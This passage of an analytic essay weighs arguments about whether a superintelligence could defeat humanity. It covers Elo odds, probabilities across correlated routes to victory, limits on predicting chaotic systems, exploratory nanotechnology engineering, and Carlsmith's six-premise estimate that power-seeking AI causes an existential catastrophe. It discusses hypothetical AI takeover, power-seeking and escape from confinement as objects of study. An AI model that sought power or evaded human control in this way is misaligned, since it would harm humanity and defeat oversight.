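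E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Under the Elo formula, a lead of 400 rating points gives an expected score of 0.91 per game, and a lead of 800 gives 0.99. Stockfish is roughly 2,000 points ahead of an ordinary club player, who should expect the equivalent of about one win in 100,000 games. The formula uses no information about the moves, so someone can be confident that Stockfish will win without knowing how.

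But ratings come from the results of many finished games, and nobody has competed against a superintelligence. To be as confident without such a record, Yudkowsky and Soares need a large gap in ability, a task that leaves room for skill, and many routes to victory, where failure on one isn't a sign that the others will fail too. The superintelligence must also be trying to win, as Stockfish always is. Quirk agrees that a superintelligence could defeat humanity but is less persuaded that it would decide to.

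A superintelligence is by definition better than humans at almost every mental task, but the definition doesn't specify by how much. A chess player rated 50 points above an opponent is the better player but scores only 57 per cent on average. Kevin Kelly, writing on his site The Technium in 2017, also rejects the idea that intelligence is a single quantity that can be turned up like volume. If he is right, there are gaps in particular skills but no general gap to measure. Even then, a machine that beat every human at almost every mental task would presumably be ahead in strategy, persuasion and engineering. But we still wouldn't know how large each lead was, or how much it would count against eight billion people who already control the world's factories and armies.

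Chess supports the general principle better than it supports applying that principle to a war between a superintelligence and humanity. The rules of chess are fixed and known to both players, and Stockfish's developers could test it over millions of games played under exactly those rules. A machine could rehearse a war with humanity only in simulation, where it would be limited by whatever the simulation left out, just as the simulated circuits could never have picked up a radio signal. The lack of fixed rules in a war could help either side. A superintelligence might do something nobody knew was possible, but people might also notice the danger and switch the computer off, which would not win a game of chess.

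### Ten routes to the same end

Suppose a superintelligence has ten ways to defeat humanity, each with a 10 per cent chance of working. If the routes are independent, the chance that all ten fail is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, so the chance that at least one works is about 65 per cent. With a hundred such routes, it rises to 99.997 per cent. A critic could correctly judge each route unlikely to work and still be wrong to conclude that humanity would probably win. Quirk warns readers of the book about this mistake.

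A more intelligent species can fail with one method and still succeed with another, because the problem that defeats the first may not affect the second. In 1932, Australian soldiers with machine guns tried to stop emus from eating wheat in Western Australia, but the birds scattered out of range, and the soldiers gave up after several weeks. Scattering did not stop bounty hunters, who claimed about 57,000 bounties in six months of 1934.

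The calculation changes if the routes share a cause of failure. Suppose that with probability c a common factor makes all ten routes work or fail together, and that otherwise they are independent. Each route still has a 10 per cent chance of working, and c is also the correlation between any two routes. The chance that at least one works is then about 0.65 − 0.55c.

| Correlation between routes | Chance that at least one works |
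|---|---|
| 0 | 65% |
| 0.25 | 51% |
| 0.5 | 38% |
| 0.75 | 24% |
| 1 | 10% |

Suppose every route depends on one condition, for example that a machine can develop new weapons with very little laboratory work. If the condition has a 20 per cent chance of holding, and each route has a 50 per cent chance of working if it holds and none if it doesn't, each route again has a 10 per cent chance overall. But the chance that at least one works is only about 20 per cent, and ninety more such routes would leave it there. Justifying a higher estimate would require arguing that the shared condition is more likely to hold.

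In the story told in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the AI keeps trying various tactics, and it doesn't matter which of them works. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with most of the book, but in his review he identifies three "hard steps" that the story needs whichever tactics succeed: the AI's many copies work together, they get well ahead of every other AI, and nobody realises what is happening in time to organise a response. He doesn't think people would be safe if one of these steps failed, because he expects competition between several superintelligences to end badly too. His point is fair, but it needs a separate argument.

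Attempts can also affect one another. A failed cyberattack might alert people and make the next plan harder, or it might teach the machine something that makes the next plan easier. The 10 per cent figure was also invented. At 1 per cent each, ten independent routes give less than a 10 per cent chance in total. Carroll's argument should push routes that need new forces well below 1 per cent, but it doesn't apply to engineered viruses or cyberattacks. The calculation also covers only one stage of the prediction, because it assumes that somebody builds the machine and that it turns against people.

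### Where skill stops helping

Any careful player can force a draw in noughts and crosses, so a superintelligence could not beat a child who had learned to block. AI Impacts notes that an AI may have little room to outperform people at a task, either because people already do it almost perfectly or because nobody, however clever, could do it well. Its main example of the second case is predicting a chaotic system, in which small errors grow exponentially.

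Heninger (2023) calculates such a limit in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* for a ball bouncing without friction between three discs, each with a radius R of 2 cm, separated by gaps L of at least 5 cm. If two balls approach a disc on parallel paths a tiny distance d apart, they hit parts of its curved surface that face in slightly different directions, and their paths then diverge by an angle of at least 2d/R. By the next disc, they are at least 2Ld/R, or 5d, apart. An error in the ball's position therefore grows by a factor of at least 5ᴺ after N bounces. An initial error of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the size of an atom, grows to at least 2.4 cm after 12 bounces. This is more than the radius of a disc, so nobody can predict whether the ball will hit the next one.

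Heninger calls 12 bounces a limit in principle for any intelligence. That seems too strict, because the position of a whole ball can be more definite than the width of one atom. For an ordinary 80-gram pinball, Heisenberg's uncertainty principle sets the limit on precision nearer 10⁻¹⁷ metres. But each extra bounce requires a measurement five times better, so a ten-million-fold improvement in precision raises the limit only to about 22 bounces, and his general point still holds. AI Impacts gives the more familiar example of weather, where detailed forecasts become worse than historical averages after about ten days. For some systems, even perfect measurement may not be enough, and Quanta Magazine's *‘Next-Level’ Chaos Traces the True Limit of Predictability* (2025) reports that physicists have described such systems in theory.

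A player can be very good at pinball without predicting the ball's path far ahead. Heninger explains that professionals catch the ball on the flippers and aim for ramps that return it to them, so they mostly avoid the chaotic part of the table. In the LessWrong discussion of *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Gwern Branwen objects that this undermines the post's conclusion about skill. He says experts can keep a ball in play for days, until they are too tired to continue. He adds that fast control can replace long-range prediction. If a player could nudge the ball after every bounce, any error in its position would grow only fivefold between corrections, so measuring the position to within 2 mm would keep the ball within 1 cm of the intended path. Fusion experiments use fast but fairly simple control systems to contain extremely chaotic hot gas in much the same way.

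*Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* adds that the argument from chaos proves too much, because people have built a civilisation despite facing the same weather and the same bouncing balls. To show that a superintelligence could do little better, one would have to show that people have already found nearly all the regularities worth exploiting, which a calculation about pinball cannot do.

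However, replies to AI Impacts on LessWrong note that controlling a chaotic system requires repeated intervention, and that an opponent who reacts faster can cancel the interventions. So chaos is a greater obstacle to a plan that depends on a single action than to one the machine can keep adjusting. A reader of the newsletter Understanding AI asked which outcomes of wars and economic policies are predictable and which are chaotic. Nobody has answered that question, which matters more than the number of bounces.

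Skill may also fail to make up for a bad starting position. One participant in the pinball discussion said that even an infinitely intelligent Go player would lose to an average human who started with enough extra stones. Similarly, a machine without factories, laboratories or weapons might lose to people who had all three. Another participant accepted the point about Go but replied that people are trying to give AI systems as many stones as possible. That seems right, but it means the outcome depends partly on how much access people give the machines, which people can still decide.

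### Guns, helicopters and photographs

Yudkowsky and Soares's best guess is that a superintelligence would use technology we did not think possible, as if we were the Aztecs facing guns. In a 2025 essay, the blogger Scott Alexander used a similar comparison, with a chimpanzee that feels safe in a tree because it cannot conceive of a helicopter. The Aztecs could not have listed firearms among the dangers they faced, and the chimpanzee's failure to imagine a helicopter is no evidence against helicopters. So our failure to think of a way for a superintelligence to win is rather weak evidence that it would lose.

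These examples are weaker evidence of how such a conflict would go. The Aztecs drove Hernán Cortés out of their capital in 1520 and killed hundreds of his men. He took the city the next year with the help of tens of thousands of local allies, after a smallpox epidemic had killed a large part of the population. Guns were only part of the reason, and the Spaniards were not more intelligent than the Aztecs. The helicopter example does involve a difference in intelligence, but people had modern brains for hundreds of thousands of years before anyone built a helicopter. They needed accumulated knowledge, metalworking and many failed experiments. An AI would inherit all the knowledge people have written down, but it might need more experiments to get as far beyond us as a helicopter is beyond a chimpanzee.

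Alexander's essay also included a test in which he gave o3, an OpenAI model, photographs chosen to contain very few clues and asked where they had been taken. One showed a flat, almost featureless plain near the border between Texas and New Mexico, and o3 named the right region. Another showed rocks on a mountainside in Nepal, and o3 placed them close to the correct village. It did much worse with a student's room and a close-up of a lawn. Most people would have said that the plain could be almost anywhere, underestimating how much information the picture contained.

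A few photographs chosen by one person can't show how often such intuitions fail, but there is some other evidence. *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For "Magic" Is Pretty Low*, a LessWrong post from the same year, describes a video in which Trevor Rainbolt identified Indonesia from a photograph of blue sky. Commenters answered that the video was a selection of his best guesses and that his skill came largely from practice. They also reported that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 4,085 points on a test of identifying places from photographs, against perhaps 4,700 or 4,800 for Rainbolt at his best. Programs trained specially for the task, they said, had beaten him for years.

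The post's example of Joaquín Guzmán is weaker evidence than the photographs. The post cites Guzmán, who supposedly ran a drug empire from prison, as a reason to doubt that anyone could confine a superintelligence. But a commenter quoted an account in which Guzmán's brother ran the business while associates brought in suitcases of cash to bribe the guards. Guzmán seems to have relied more on money and loyal associates than on exceptional intelligence, whereas o3 had little except the pictures and what it had learned in training. Still, the soil, grass and light on the plain held real clues. The test shows that people can underestimate how much is in the evidence, but it does not show that every apparent impossibility has a solution.

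### What would count against the prediction

Someone who relies on the Aztec analogy can answer any objection. If a critic shows that one weapon would not work, they can say the machine would use another. If the critic shows that no known weapon would work, they can say it would use one we can't imagine, and that an Aztec would have been just as confident as the critic. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* complains that the book offers thought experiments where it needs extraordinary evidence. That is a fair criticism of this use of the analogy. If we would fail to imagine the winning weapon whether or not one exists, our failure has a likelihood ratio of 1 and can't make us more confident that the machine would win.

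The prediction becomes testable if its defenders apply it to skill instead of secret weapons. Researchers could see whether more capable AI systems keep improving at tasks where others oppose them, such as negotiation or cyberattacks, or whether the gains level off as they do in noughts and crosses. They could give the weaker side more computers, more warning or sole control of the equipment, and measure how much help offsets a given lead in ability. They could also record why each route fails. If most failed for the same reason, such as a need for slow laboratory work, the routes would be strongly correlated and the 65 per cent would be much too high.

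Suppose someone is 90% confident that a superintelligence could defeat humanity. She thinks gains have a 20% chance of levelling off early if this claim is true, and a 60% chance if it is false. If gains do level off early, the likelihood ratio is one third, so her odds fall from 9:1 to 3:1 and her confidence to 75%. These numbers are invented, but a real forecaster could write down her own before seeing the results.

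She might object that the tested systems are not superintelligent. That is a good reason to choose a ratio closer to 1, but the same caution applies when weaker systems succeed. If tests on weaker systems are not evidence about a superintelligence, then Stockfish's victories and o3's photographs are not evidence about one either.

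## Arguing from known physics to technologies nobody has built

Another way to argue about future technology is to design a particular device and calculate whether it could work. Yudkowsky and Soares do this in the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, where they try to show how far today's engineering is from its limits. The method comes mainly from the American engineer Eric Drexler, who calls it *exploratory engineering*, or theoretical applied science. He discusses it in an appendix to *Nanosystems*, his 1992 book about machines that would assemble products atom by atom.

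An exploratory engineer starts from well-tested science, picks a design simple enough to analyse, and leaves large safety margins wherever the numbers are uncertain. If the design still works on paper, she claims that a device at least that good is possible, but not that she knows how to build it or when anyone will. *Theoretical Applied Science*, an online introduction to the method, excludes wormholes because the theory behind them is too new, and breakthroughs in weather forecasting because they would need science that nobody has done. The method therefore can't help assess claims about new physics.

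Drexler designed his computers around sliding diamond rods because in 1992 these were easier to analyse than electronics of the same size, not because he thought they were the best way to compute. Four years later, he and the computer scientist Ralph Merkle analysed a less cautious design and calculated that it would give off 10,000 times less heat per operation than the rod design.

An older example is the rocket. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) recalls that Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, showed in 1903 that rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before one reached space. If a rocket's exhaust leaves at speed u, and burning the fuel reduces its mass from m₀ to m₁, it gains a speed of

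v = u ln(m₀/m₁)

A rocket must reach 11.2 km/s to escape the Earth. Burning hydrogen in oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4 km/s, so the rocket must start out about 13 times as heavy as it ends up, ignoring air resistance and the pull of gravity on the way up, which is hard but not absurd. Gunpowder gives an exhaust speed of roughly 1 km/s, so the rocket would have to start out about 73,000 times as heavy as it ends up.

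Tsiolkovsky was right about gunpowder, but it would have been wrong to conclude that no solid fuel could reach orbit. In 1961 an American rocket put a satellite into orbit using only solid fuels, which were much better than gunpowder. It is harder to show that something can't be done than that it can, because you have to rule out every design instead of finding one good one. Epoch AI admits that it chose its examples to make a point and that the failures might look much worse.

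An assumption that is cautious for showing that a technology could work can also lead to an underestimate of the most it could do. Drexler assumed that a single hit from radiation would disable one of his machines, which is a safe assumption for showing that they could survive. Robert Freitas, a researcher who built on Drexler's work, later used the same assumption to calculate the fastest rate at which such machines could copy themselves. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that his calculation included heavy shielding the machines might not need, so they might be able to copy themselves faster than his supposed upper limit.

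### Feynman's speck of dust

In a 1959 lecture, the physicist Richard Feynman asked how small a space could hold all the books in the world. He estimated their contents at about 10¹⁵ bits and allowed 100 atoms per bit, or 10¹⁷ atoms in total. Atoms in a solid are about a quarter of a nanometre apart, so a cube of 10¹⁷ atoms has about 460,000 along each edge and is about 0.12 mm wide. Feynman's figure was one two-hundredth of an inch, or 0.127 mm. He knew his allowance of 100 atoms was cautious, because DNA uses only about 50 per bit.

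Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with a 2-terabyte microSD card, which holds 17.6 trillion bits, or 1/57 of Feynman's total. They say its storage element is 0.6 mm per side. A cube of that width has a little over 100 times the volume of Feynman's cube, so the card stores about 1/6,000 as many bits in the same space. They credit Feynman with coming within three orders of magnitude of what engineers achieved, but the gap is nearly four by their own figures.

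The real gap is probably much larger. A stack of memory chips could plausibly be 0.6 mm thick, but the chips in such a card are around a centimetre across. A stack measuring 10 × 10 × 0.6 mm would store about 1.7 million times less per unit volume than Feynman's cube. Most of that stack is silicon that only supports the memory, and excluding it from the volume might reduce the factor to a few hundred thousand.

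None of this counts against Feynman's claim that physics allows such dense storage. In 2012 researchers at Harvard stored a book in synthetic DNA and read it back, and in 2016 physicists in Delft stored a kilobyte in the positions of chlorine atoms on cold copper. But Feynman's calculation didn't show how long it would take to reach that density in ordinary products, which still fall far short of it 67 years later. The calculation also left out the speed and cost of reading and writing, the main reasons people don't keep their photographs in DNA.

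### An artificial red blood cell

Freitas's design from 1998 is more ambitious. He wanted to replace the red blood cell with a hard sphere one micrometre wide, filled with compressed oxygen. The most important number is the strength of the vessel. A thin spherical shell of radius r and thickness t, holding gas at pressure p, is under a stress of about

σ = pr / 2t

Drexler expected atom-by-atom manufacturing to produce parts with a strength of 5 × 10¹⁰ pascals. At that strength, a shell with a radius of half a micrometre and walls 50 nanometres thick would burst at around 10¹⁰ pascals, or 100,000 atmospheres. Freitas calculated the same limit for a vessel of diamond or corundum (the mineral in sapphires) and proposed filling it to 1,000 atmospheres, which leaves a hundredfold safety margin.

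Freitas concluded that his cells would deliver 236 times as much oxygen as natural ones of the same volume. A rough check suggests that this is plausible. At body temperature and 1,000 atmospheres, an ideal gas has about 24 billion molecules per cubic micrometre. A red blood cell with a volume of about 90 cubic micrometres has about 280 million haemoglobin molecules, each of which can carry four oxygen molecules. That is about 12 million oxygen molecules per cubic micrometre, so the compressed gas has around 1,900 times as many. Freitas's figure is about an eighth of this. The difference leaves room for the walls, the machinery and a store of carbon dioxide, and allows for oxygen being less dense than an ideal gas at such pressures.

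According to Yudkowsky and Soares, a person with these artificial cells could hold their breath for about four hours. A resting adult uses about 60 litres of oxygen gas in that time, which would fit into about half a litre of the cells.

If flaws in the crystal removed 90 per cent of the vessel's strength, it would still be ten times stronger than necessary. But the cell also needs pumps, sensors, a small computer and an engine that runs on glucose from the blood, and a strong wall doesn't make any of these more likely to work. Freitas argued that the body should tolerate a diamond surface because some medical implants already have diamond-like coatings. That argument is fair for a coating, but nobody has tried putting trillions of diamond spheres into someone's bloodstream.

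Yudkowsky and Soares agree that this exact design might well fail. They reply that engineers need only one design that works, and that early failures didn't make aeroplanes impossible. But most designs of this kind need a way to assemble flawless crystals to an exact plan, so they could all fail for the same reason, as the ten routes to victory might.

### Four claims

People use calculations like these to support four claims:

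1. Known physics allows the device.
2. Somebody could build it, starting from tools we have.
3. An AI could design it with few experiments.
4. It would come soon.

Feynman's and Freitas's calculations support the claim that physics permits such devices, though more strongly for a pressure vessel than for a whole artificial cell. They don't support the claim that we could build them, because a structure can be stable once it exists even if no known process can make it. Yudkowsky and Soares make this point themselves with the example of a one-kilogram sphere of flawless diamond, which is easy to describe and very hard to make.

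Living things provide better evidence for the second claim, but only for machines like those in cells. Algae are solar-powered factories about a micrometre across that can double their numbers in less than a day. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest starting from ribosomes, which build proteins from genetic instructions, because proteins already help to make hard materials such as bone and might make tools that make harder ones. They argue that evolution would not have done this already because, unlike an engineer, it is unlikely to put in several new parts at once. If a useful device requires five new genes, each present in a tenth of a population and none useful alone, only one organism in 100,000 has all five.

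The calculations contain almost nothing about the third and fourth claims, such as how many prototypes will fail or how long each one will take. The Oxford Martin School's *Exploring a timeless landscape* (2011), an announcement of a lecture by Drexler, says that the method can answer a "limited yet illuminating range of questions" about what physical technology could do, which seems accurate. Even *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*, a paper that works out in some detail how small fabricators could combine into a factory, says that nobody has a complete design for the fabricator itself.

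### Fingers and water

The best-known dispute about the first two claims began in September 2001, when Richard Smalley, a chemist who had shared a Nobel Prize, argued in *Scientific American* that Drexler's machines could never work. *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* (Rintamaki, 2024) summarises his two objections. The first is that a machine controlling a chemical reaction would have to hold about ten atoms at once, and there isn't room for the "fat fingers" needed to hold them. The second is that the fingers would be sticky, because an atom that bonds to a tool won't necessarily come off.

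Drexler replied that his tools needed to control perhaps three atoms, not ten, and that experimenters had already placed single atoms where they wanted them. In 1990, IBM physicists had spelled out the company's name with 35 xenon atoms. Stronger evidence came in 2003, when a Japanese group removed single silicon atoms from a surface and put others back. They did this at −195 °C in a vacuum, by pressing on the surface with the very fine tip of an atomic force microscope.

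In their last exchange, in 2003, Smalley accepted that enzymes and ribosomes do precise chemistry. But he said that these work in water and that living things have never made steel or a silicon crystal, and he asked what chemistry Drexler would use instead. Drexler answered that his machines would need neither enzymes nor water, because they would push reactive molecules together mechanically.

Rintamaki thinks Drexler won the debate with Smalley. Drexler did win on Smalley's first argument, because a single working example refutes a claim of impossibility. Smalley's later question was harder to answer, because placing one silicon atom doesn't show that a machine could place millions of carbon atoms in the right order.

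### Heat and errors

Richard Jones, a British physicist, takes a more moderate position in *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, a post on his blog Soft Machines. He finds no obvious errors in *Nanosystems* and agrees that cells prove that molecular machines are possible. But he thinks Drexler's supporters underestimate the strong attraction between surfaces and the constant shaking caused by heat, which both matter much more at small scales.

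The shaking is easy to estimate. If an arm has stiffness s, heat makes its tip wander by about

x = √(kT/s)

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature, a stiff arm with s = 10 newtons per metre wanders by about 0.02 nanometres, roughly an eighth of the distance between bonded carbon atoms in diamond. An arm a hundred times softer wanders ten times as far, which is more than that distance, so it could easily attach an atom in the wrong place.

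Rintamaki says that *Nanosystems* already dealt with this in detail, and the book does have chapters on positional uncertainty and on errors. Both men may be right. Heat isn't a serious problem for a stiff arm in a cold vacuum, but somebody has to make the first stiff arm with softer tools. Jones writes that the route from soft machines to hard ones is unclear, and that its supporters disagree on where to start. Drexler preferred to begin with biological materials, while Freitas and Merkle wanted to go straight to diamond. Jones also complains that many components in *Nanosystems* are "black boxes", meaning Drexler describes what they do but not how they do it.

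In 2006 a committee of the US National Academies examined the idea in *A Matter of Size*, a review of the government's nanotechnology programme. It concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast or accurately such factories would work, or which line of research might lead to them. The committee did not call the idea impossible, and it recommended funding experiments to test the theory.

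The defence that Drexler's figures were meant to be lower bounds, so uncertainty about the exact performance doesn't matter, works for strength but less well for errors. One of Drexler's designs is a gear of about 3,500 atoms. If one placement in a thousand fails, about 3 per cent of the gears come out perfect, compared with 99.7 per cent if one in a million fails. A machine might tolerate or correct some mistakes, but we can't tell from a design on paper which of these error rates a real tool would have.

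### Why simulation doesn't settle it

An AI could in principle calculate the error rate instead of measuring it, but as with the copper-oxide ceramics, solving the known equation exactly is hopeless. The smallest repeating unit of salt has 28 electrons. If a program represents space very crudely, with 10 points in each direction, it needs 1,000 numbers to describe one electron and 1,000²⁸, or 10⁸⁴, to describe all 28, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

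Physicists use approximations instead. With a common fast method, the work grows as the cube of the number of electrons, and with a more accurate method it grows as the fourth power. Suppose a supercomputer needs one minute for 100 electrons with the fast method and 100 minutes with the more accurate one.

| Electrons | Cheaper method | More accurate method |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 minute | 1.7 hours |
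| 1,000 | 17 hours | 1.9 years |
| 10,000 | 1.9 years | 19,000 years |

Drexler's gear probably has more than 10,000 electrons that matter for bonding. The better method isn't always accurate. In one published comparison, its figure for the energy gap that makes diamond an insulator was off by 8 per cent, while the simplest version of the method that needs less computation often gets such gaps wrong by a factor of two.

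This objection is weaker for finished parts than for the process of making them. A gear whose bonds never break behaves much like a set of balls on springs, which a laptop can simulate. But attaching an atom means breaking and forming bonds, and the rate of such a reaction depends exponentially on its energy barrier. An error of 0.1 eV in the barrier changes the rate at room temperature by a factor of nearly 50.

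AI may reduce the computing needed for accurate calculations. In 2025 researchers at Microsoft reported a neural network called Skala that supplies the part of density functional theory physicists have to approximate. Its typical error in the energy needed to separate small molecules into atoms was around 0.04 eV. The network learned from very accurate calculations on small molecules, and laboratory tests would be needed to show whether it is as accurate for a tool tip touching a diamond surface.

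### What happened in the laboratory

*Mechanosynthesis* means building molecules by pressing atoms into place. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023), by the physicist titotal, describes an attempt to develop it called the Nanofactory Collaboration, which Freitas and Merkle started in the early 2000s to build diamond structures. The collaboration expected to mass-produce complex parts by 2023 and to have commercial nanofactories by 2030.

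Most of its work was theoretical. One paper studied a tool that would place a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface and withdraw. The tool must bond to the carbon and then break that bond, which is like laying a brick with glue on your hand. The calculations showed that the pair would readily attach to the surface. But pulling the tool away then meant overcoming a barrier of about 5 eV, and it took less energy for the carbon to come away with the tool than to stay behind. In simulations, the pair stayed on the surface in one trial out of five with a germanium tip and in none with a silicon tip. Two tools that touched could also fuse and become useless.

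In a later, more detailed simulation, the germanium tool succeeded every time. titotal finds this hard to believe, though a reader suggested that vibrational energy, which the first calculation left out, might explain it. Neither could settle the matter by argument, and nobody tested the tool.

Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, led the only experimental team. He had criticized the idea before he agreed to try it. His team gave up on diamond after ten months because they could not get usable atomic-scale images of the surface, which only one group had ever managed. Without an image, nobody could tell whether an atom had ended up in the right place. The team switched to silicon and made a tiny mechanical switch that flips when a tip pushes it. Calculations about the best tool for diamond had not shown that the surface would be so hard to see.

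This record makes the second claim slightly less probable. The project was small and short of money, and titotal insists it was respectable research. He guesses that Drexler's kind of manufacturing is at least 60 years away at the present rate, if it ever comes. Readers on LessWrong objected that progress by a few underfunded people is poor evidence about what a superintelligence could do. They have a point, but the difficulty with the images came from the material, so an AI would have had to overcome it too.

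### Recent progress

Some atomic manufacturing works today, for a narrow purpose. To put phosphorus atoms into silicon, researchers cover a silicon surface with hydrogen, remove chosen hydrogen atoms with a microscope tip, and let in a gas that reacts only at the bare spots. In December 2025 the Australian company Silicon Quantum Computing reported an 11-qubit quantum processor built this way. The tip sets where a few atoms go and ordinary chemical reactions attach them, so the method is much closer to very fine printing than to a general-purpose assembler.

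AI has made a bigger difference to protein design. In 2025 David Baker's group at the University of Washington reported enzymes designed from scratch with the help of AI, and X-ray images of some of them matched the designs to within about the width of an atom. In the same year the company Chai Discovery said that about 16 per cent of the antibodies its software designed attached to their targets, compared with less than 0.1 per cent for earlier methods. If the company is right, the software cut the number of antibodies that must be tested to find one that attaches by more than 99 per cent. But the company still had to make the antibodies to find out which designs worked, and about five in six did not.

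Results for new materials are more mixed. Microsoft's program MatterGen, which proposes crystals with chosen properties, suggested a compound with a predicted stiffness of 200 gigapascals. A laboratory made it and measured 169. That is a good result for a first attempt, but an error of 15 per cent would ruin many devices.

Protein shapes were a favourable case for AI prediction because biologists had already spent half a century measuring them and had put well over 100,000 structures into a public database. Mechanosynthesis has only a few dozen relevant experiments, so an AI would probably have to collect the data before it could achieve a similar success there.

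### How much experiments would slow an AI

Yudkowsky and Soares expect experiments to cause little delay. They explain why in another page of the supplement, *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, but first concede that faster thinking doesn't shorten the wait for experiments. Suppose a shopping trip takes two hours of travel on horseback and one hour in the shop. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to 12 minutes, but the whole trip still takes 72 minutes, so it is only 2.5 times as fast. Similarly, if a ten-year project includes one year of waiting for experiments, thinking 10,000 times faster reduces the project to about a year. If it includes five years of waiting, the project still takes about five.

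They answer that a fast thinker would find ways to shorten the wait. It could learn more from old data, run many rough tests in parallel, build quicker equipment, or design something that works whichever theory is true. They compare software engineers, who try things constantly because each attempt takes little effort, with the designers of a space probe, who think for years because they get one launch. This shows that careful thought can replace a lot of trial and error. But the probe's designers know the relevant physics very well, and they still test nearly every part on the ground.

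The best example Yudkowsky and Soares give is Einstein's theory of general relativity. In 1919, astronomers photographed stars during an eclipse and found that the sun bends light by about as much as the theory predicts. Yudkowsky and Soares say that careful thinkers didn't need this result, because the theory already explained the odd motion of Mercury. The history partly supports them. In 1911 Einstein had predicted only half the correct bending, and he corrected this in 1915 by reasoning, before anyone had measured it. But astronomers had been measuring Mercury's motion for decades, and there are no comparable observations of diamond tool tips.

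The Human Genome Project supports a different part of the argument. It finished two years ahead of its fifteen-year schedule, and its scientists mapped most of the genome in the project's last two years. They still needed experiments, but better methods and machines let them do more of them in less time. An AI could speed up research in the same way, but somebody or something would have to build the equipment first.

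Engineers can design for every possible answer when there are only a few. Yudkowsky and Soares mention that engineers prepared early navigation satellites to run their clocks with or without a correction for relativity. That covered two possibilities, but a design with 20 independent yes-or-no uncertainties would have to cover about a million.

The number of experiments that have to be done one after another probably matters most, since parallel testing can't shorten a sequence in which each test depends on the result of the last. A hundred rounds of a week each take almost two years, however fast the designer thinks. If better reasoning cuts the number to ten and robots cut each round to a day, the same work takes ten days. Yudkowsky and Soares expect something like the second case, and titotal expects something closer to the first. He points out that a program can play a hundred thousand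 games of Go a minute, while in a laboratory somebody has to order parts, prepare samples and trace the source of contamination. Neither side has counted the rounds for any particular device.

Epoch AI suggests choosing one technology, stating exactly what the AI can do and what equipment it has, and then estimating how long development would take. The AI doesn't have to be a superintelligence, because if a billion AIs as good as top human experts could develop the technology in a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. If they couldn't, the estimate would at least show which step holds them up. In July 2026 Epoch AI could think of only one public example, Damon Binder's calculation that an economy with plenty of robots could double a simple solar-power system in weeks. Solar panels already exist, so his calculation didn't have to include the time needed to invent them.

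## Combining the steps of an argument, and allowing for its being wrong

Estimating stage by stage how long a technology would take is a kind of *decomposition*. A forecaster who can't judge a complicated outcome directly breaks it into steps, gives each step a probability, and multiplies. For two steps the rule is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A)

The multiplication rule extends to any number of steps, provided that each probability assumes all the earlier steps have happened. People dispute where to divide an argument and what numbers to put in, but not the rule itself, which is a theorem.

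### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known attempt to do this for AI is Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith estimated the probability that AI systems seeking power in ways nobody intended will cause an *existential catastrophe* by 2070, meaning an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future could be. The systems he considered outperform the best humans at tasks such as scientific research or persuasion, make plans to reach goals, and understand what they could gain from power over people. He assigned a credence to each premise of his argument, assuming that the earlier premises were true.

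| Premise (by 2070) | Credence |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
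| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is 0.051, or about 5 per cent.

Carlsmith gave reasons for each number. He put 40 per cent on the step from a trillion dollars of damage to the loss of all human power, because a trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina and the world might still recover control after that. If a reader who thinks it wouldn't recover changes that figure to 80 per cent, the total doubles. The main advantage of decomposition is that two people whose totals are 5 and 10 per cent can find out which step they disagree about.

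The total is not very stable. It ranged from about 1 per cent to about 40 per cent when Carlsmith tried low and then high estimates for the premises. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent. Even if he had become certain that such systems will be possible and affordable by 2070, the product would have risen only to 8 per cent, so he must also have become more pessimistic about some later step, or about catastrophes that the six premises leave out.

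### Why many steps tend to give low answers

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares accuses Carlsmith of what Yudkowsky calls the *multiple-stage fallacy*, and thinks this method lowered Carlsmith's estimate. People who want to look reasonably uncertain avoid saying 2 per cent or 98 per cent, so they give numbers closer to 50. Multiplying n steps at 50 per cent each gives 1/2ⁿ, which is 12.5 per cent for three steps and 1.6 per cent for six, whatever the subject.

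Soares's example is a forecast by Nate Silver, an American statistician who writes about elections. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump about a 50 per cent chance at each stage and arrived at an overall chance of 2 per cent, but Trump won the nomination.

Events with a probability of 2 per cent do happen, so the result alone doesn't show that Silver was wrong. But his stages probably had a common cause. Suppose there was a 30 per cent chance that Trump was a very effective campaigner, who would survive each stage with probability 0.9, and a 70 per cent chance that he was an ordinary one, who would survive each with probability 0.33. At the start, his chance at any single stage is 50 per cent, as in Silver's forecast. His chance of surviving all six is

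0.3 × 0.9⁶ + 0.7 × 0.33⁶ ≈ 0.16

which is ten times 1/2⁶. Anyone who has watched him survive five stages should be fairly sure by then that he is an effective campaigner, and should give him 89 per cent at the sixth. The multiplication rule already requires this. A forecaster breaks it when she writes down what she thinks of the sixth stage today, without imagining that the other five have gone his way.

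Carlsmith had warned of this problem himself. In his replies to Soares, he named some possible common causes, such as very fast progress in AI or society being generally bad at handling danger. He was also considering whether a trillion-dollar disaster and a total loss of power were more closely linked than he had assumed. But he doubted that everything was linked, because the difficulty of a technical problem has little to do with how soon people face it.

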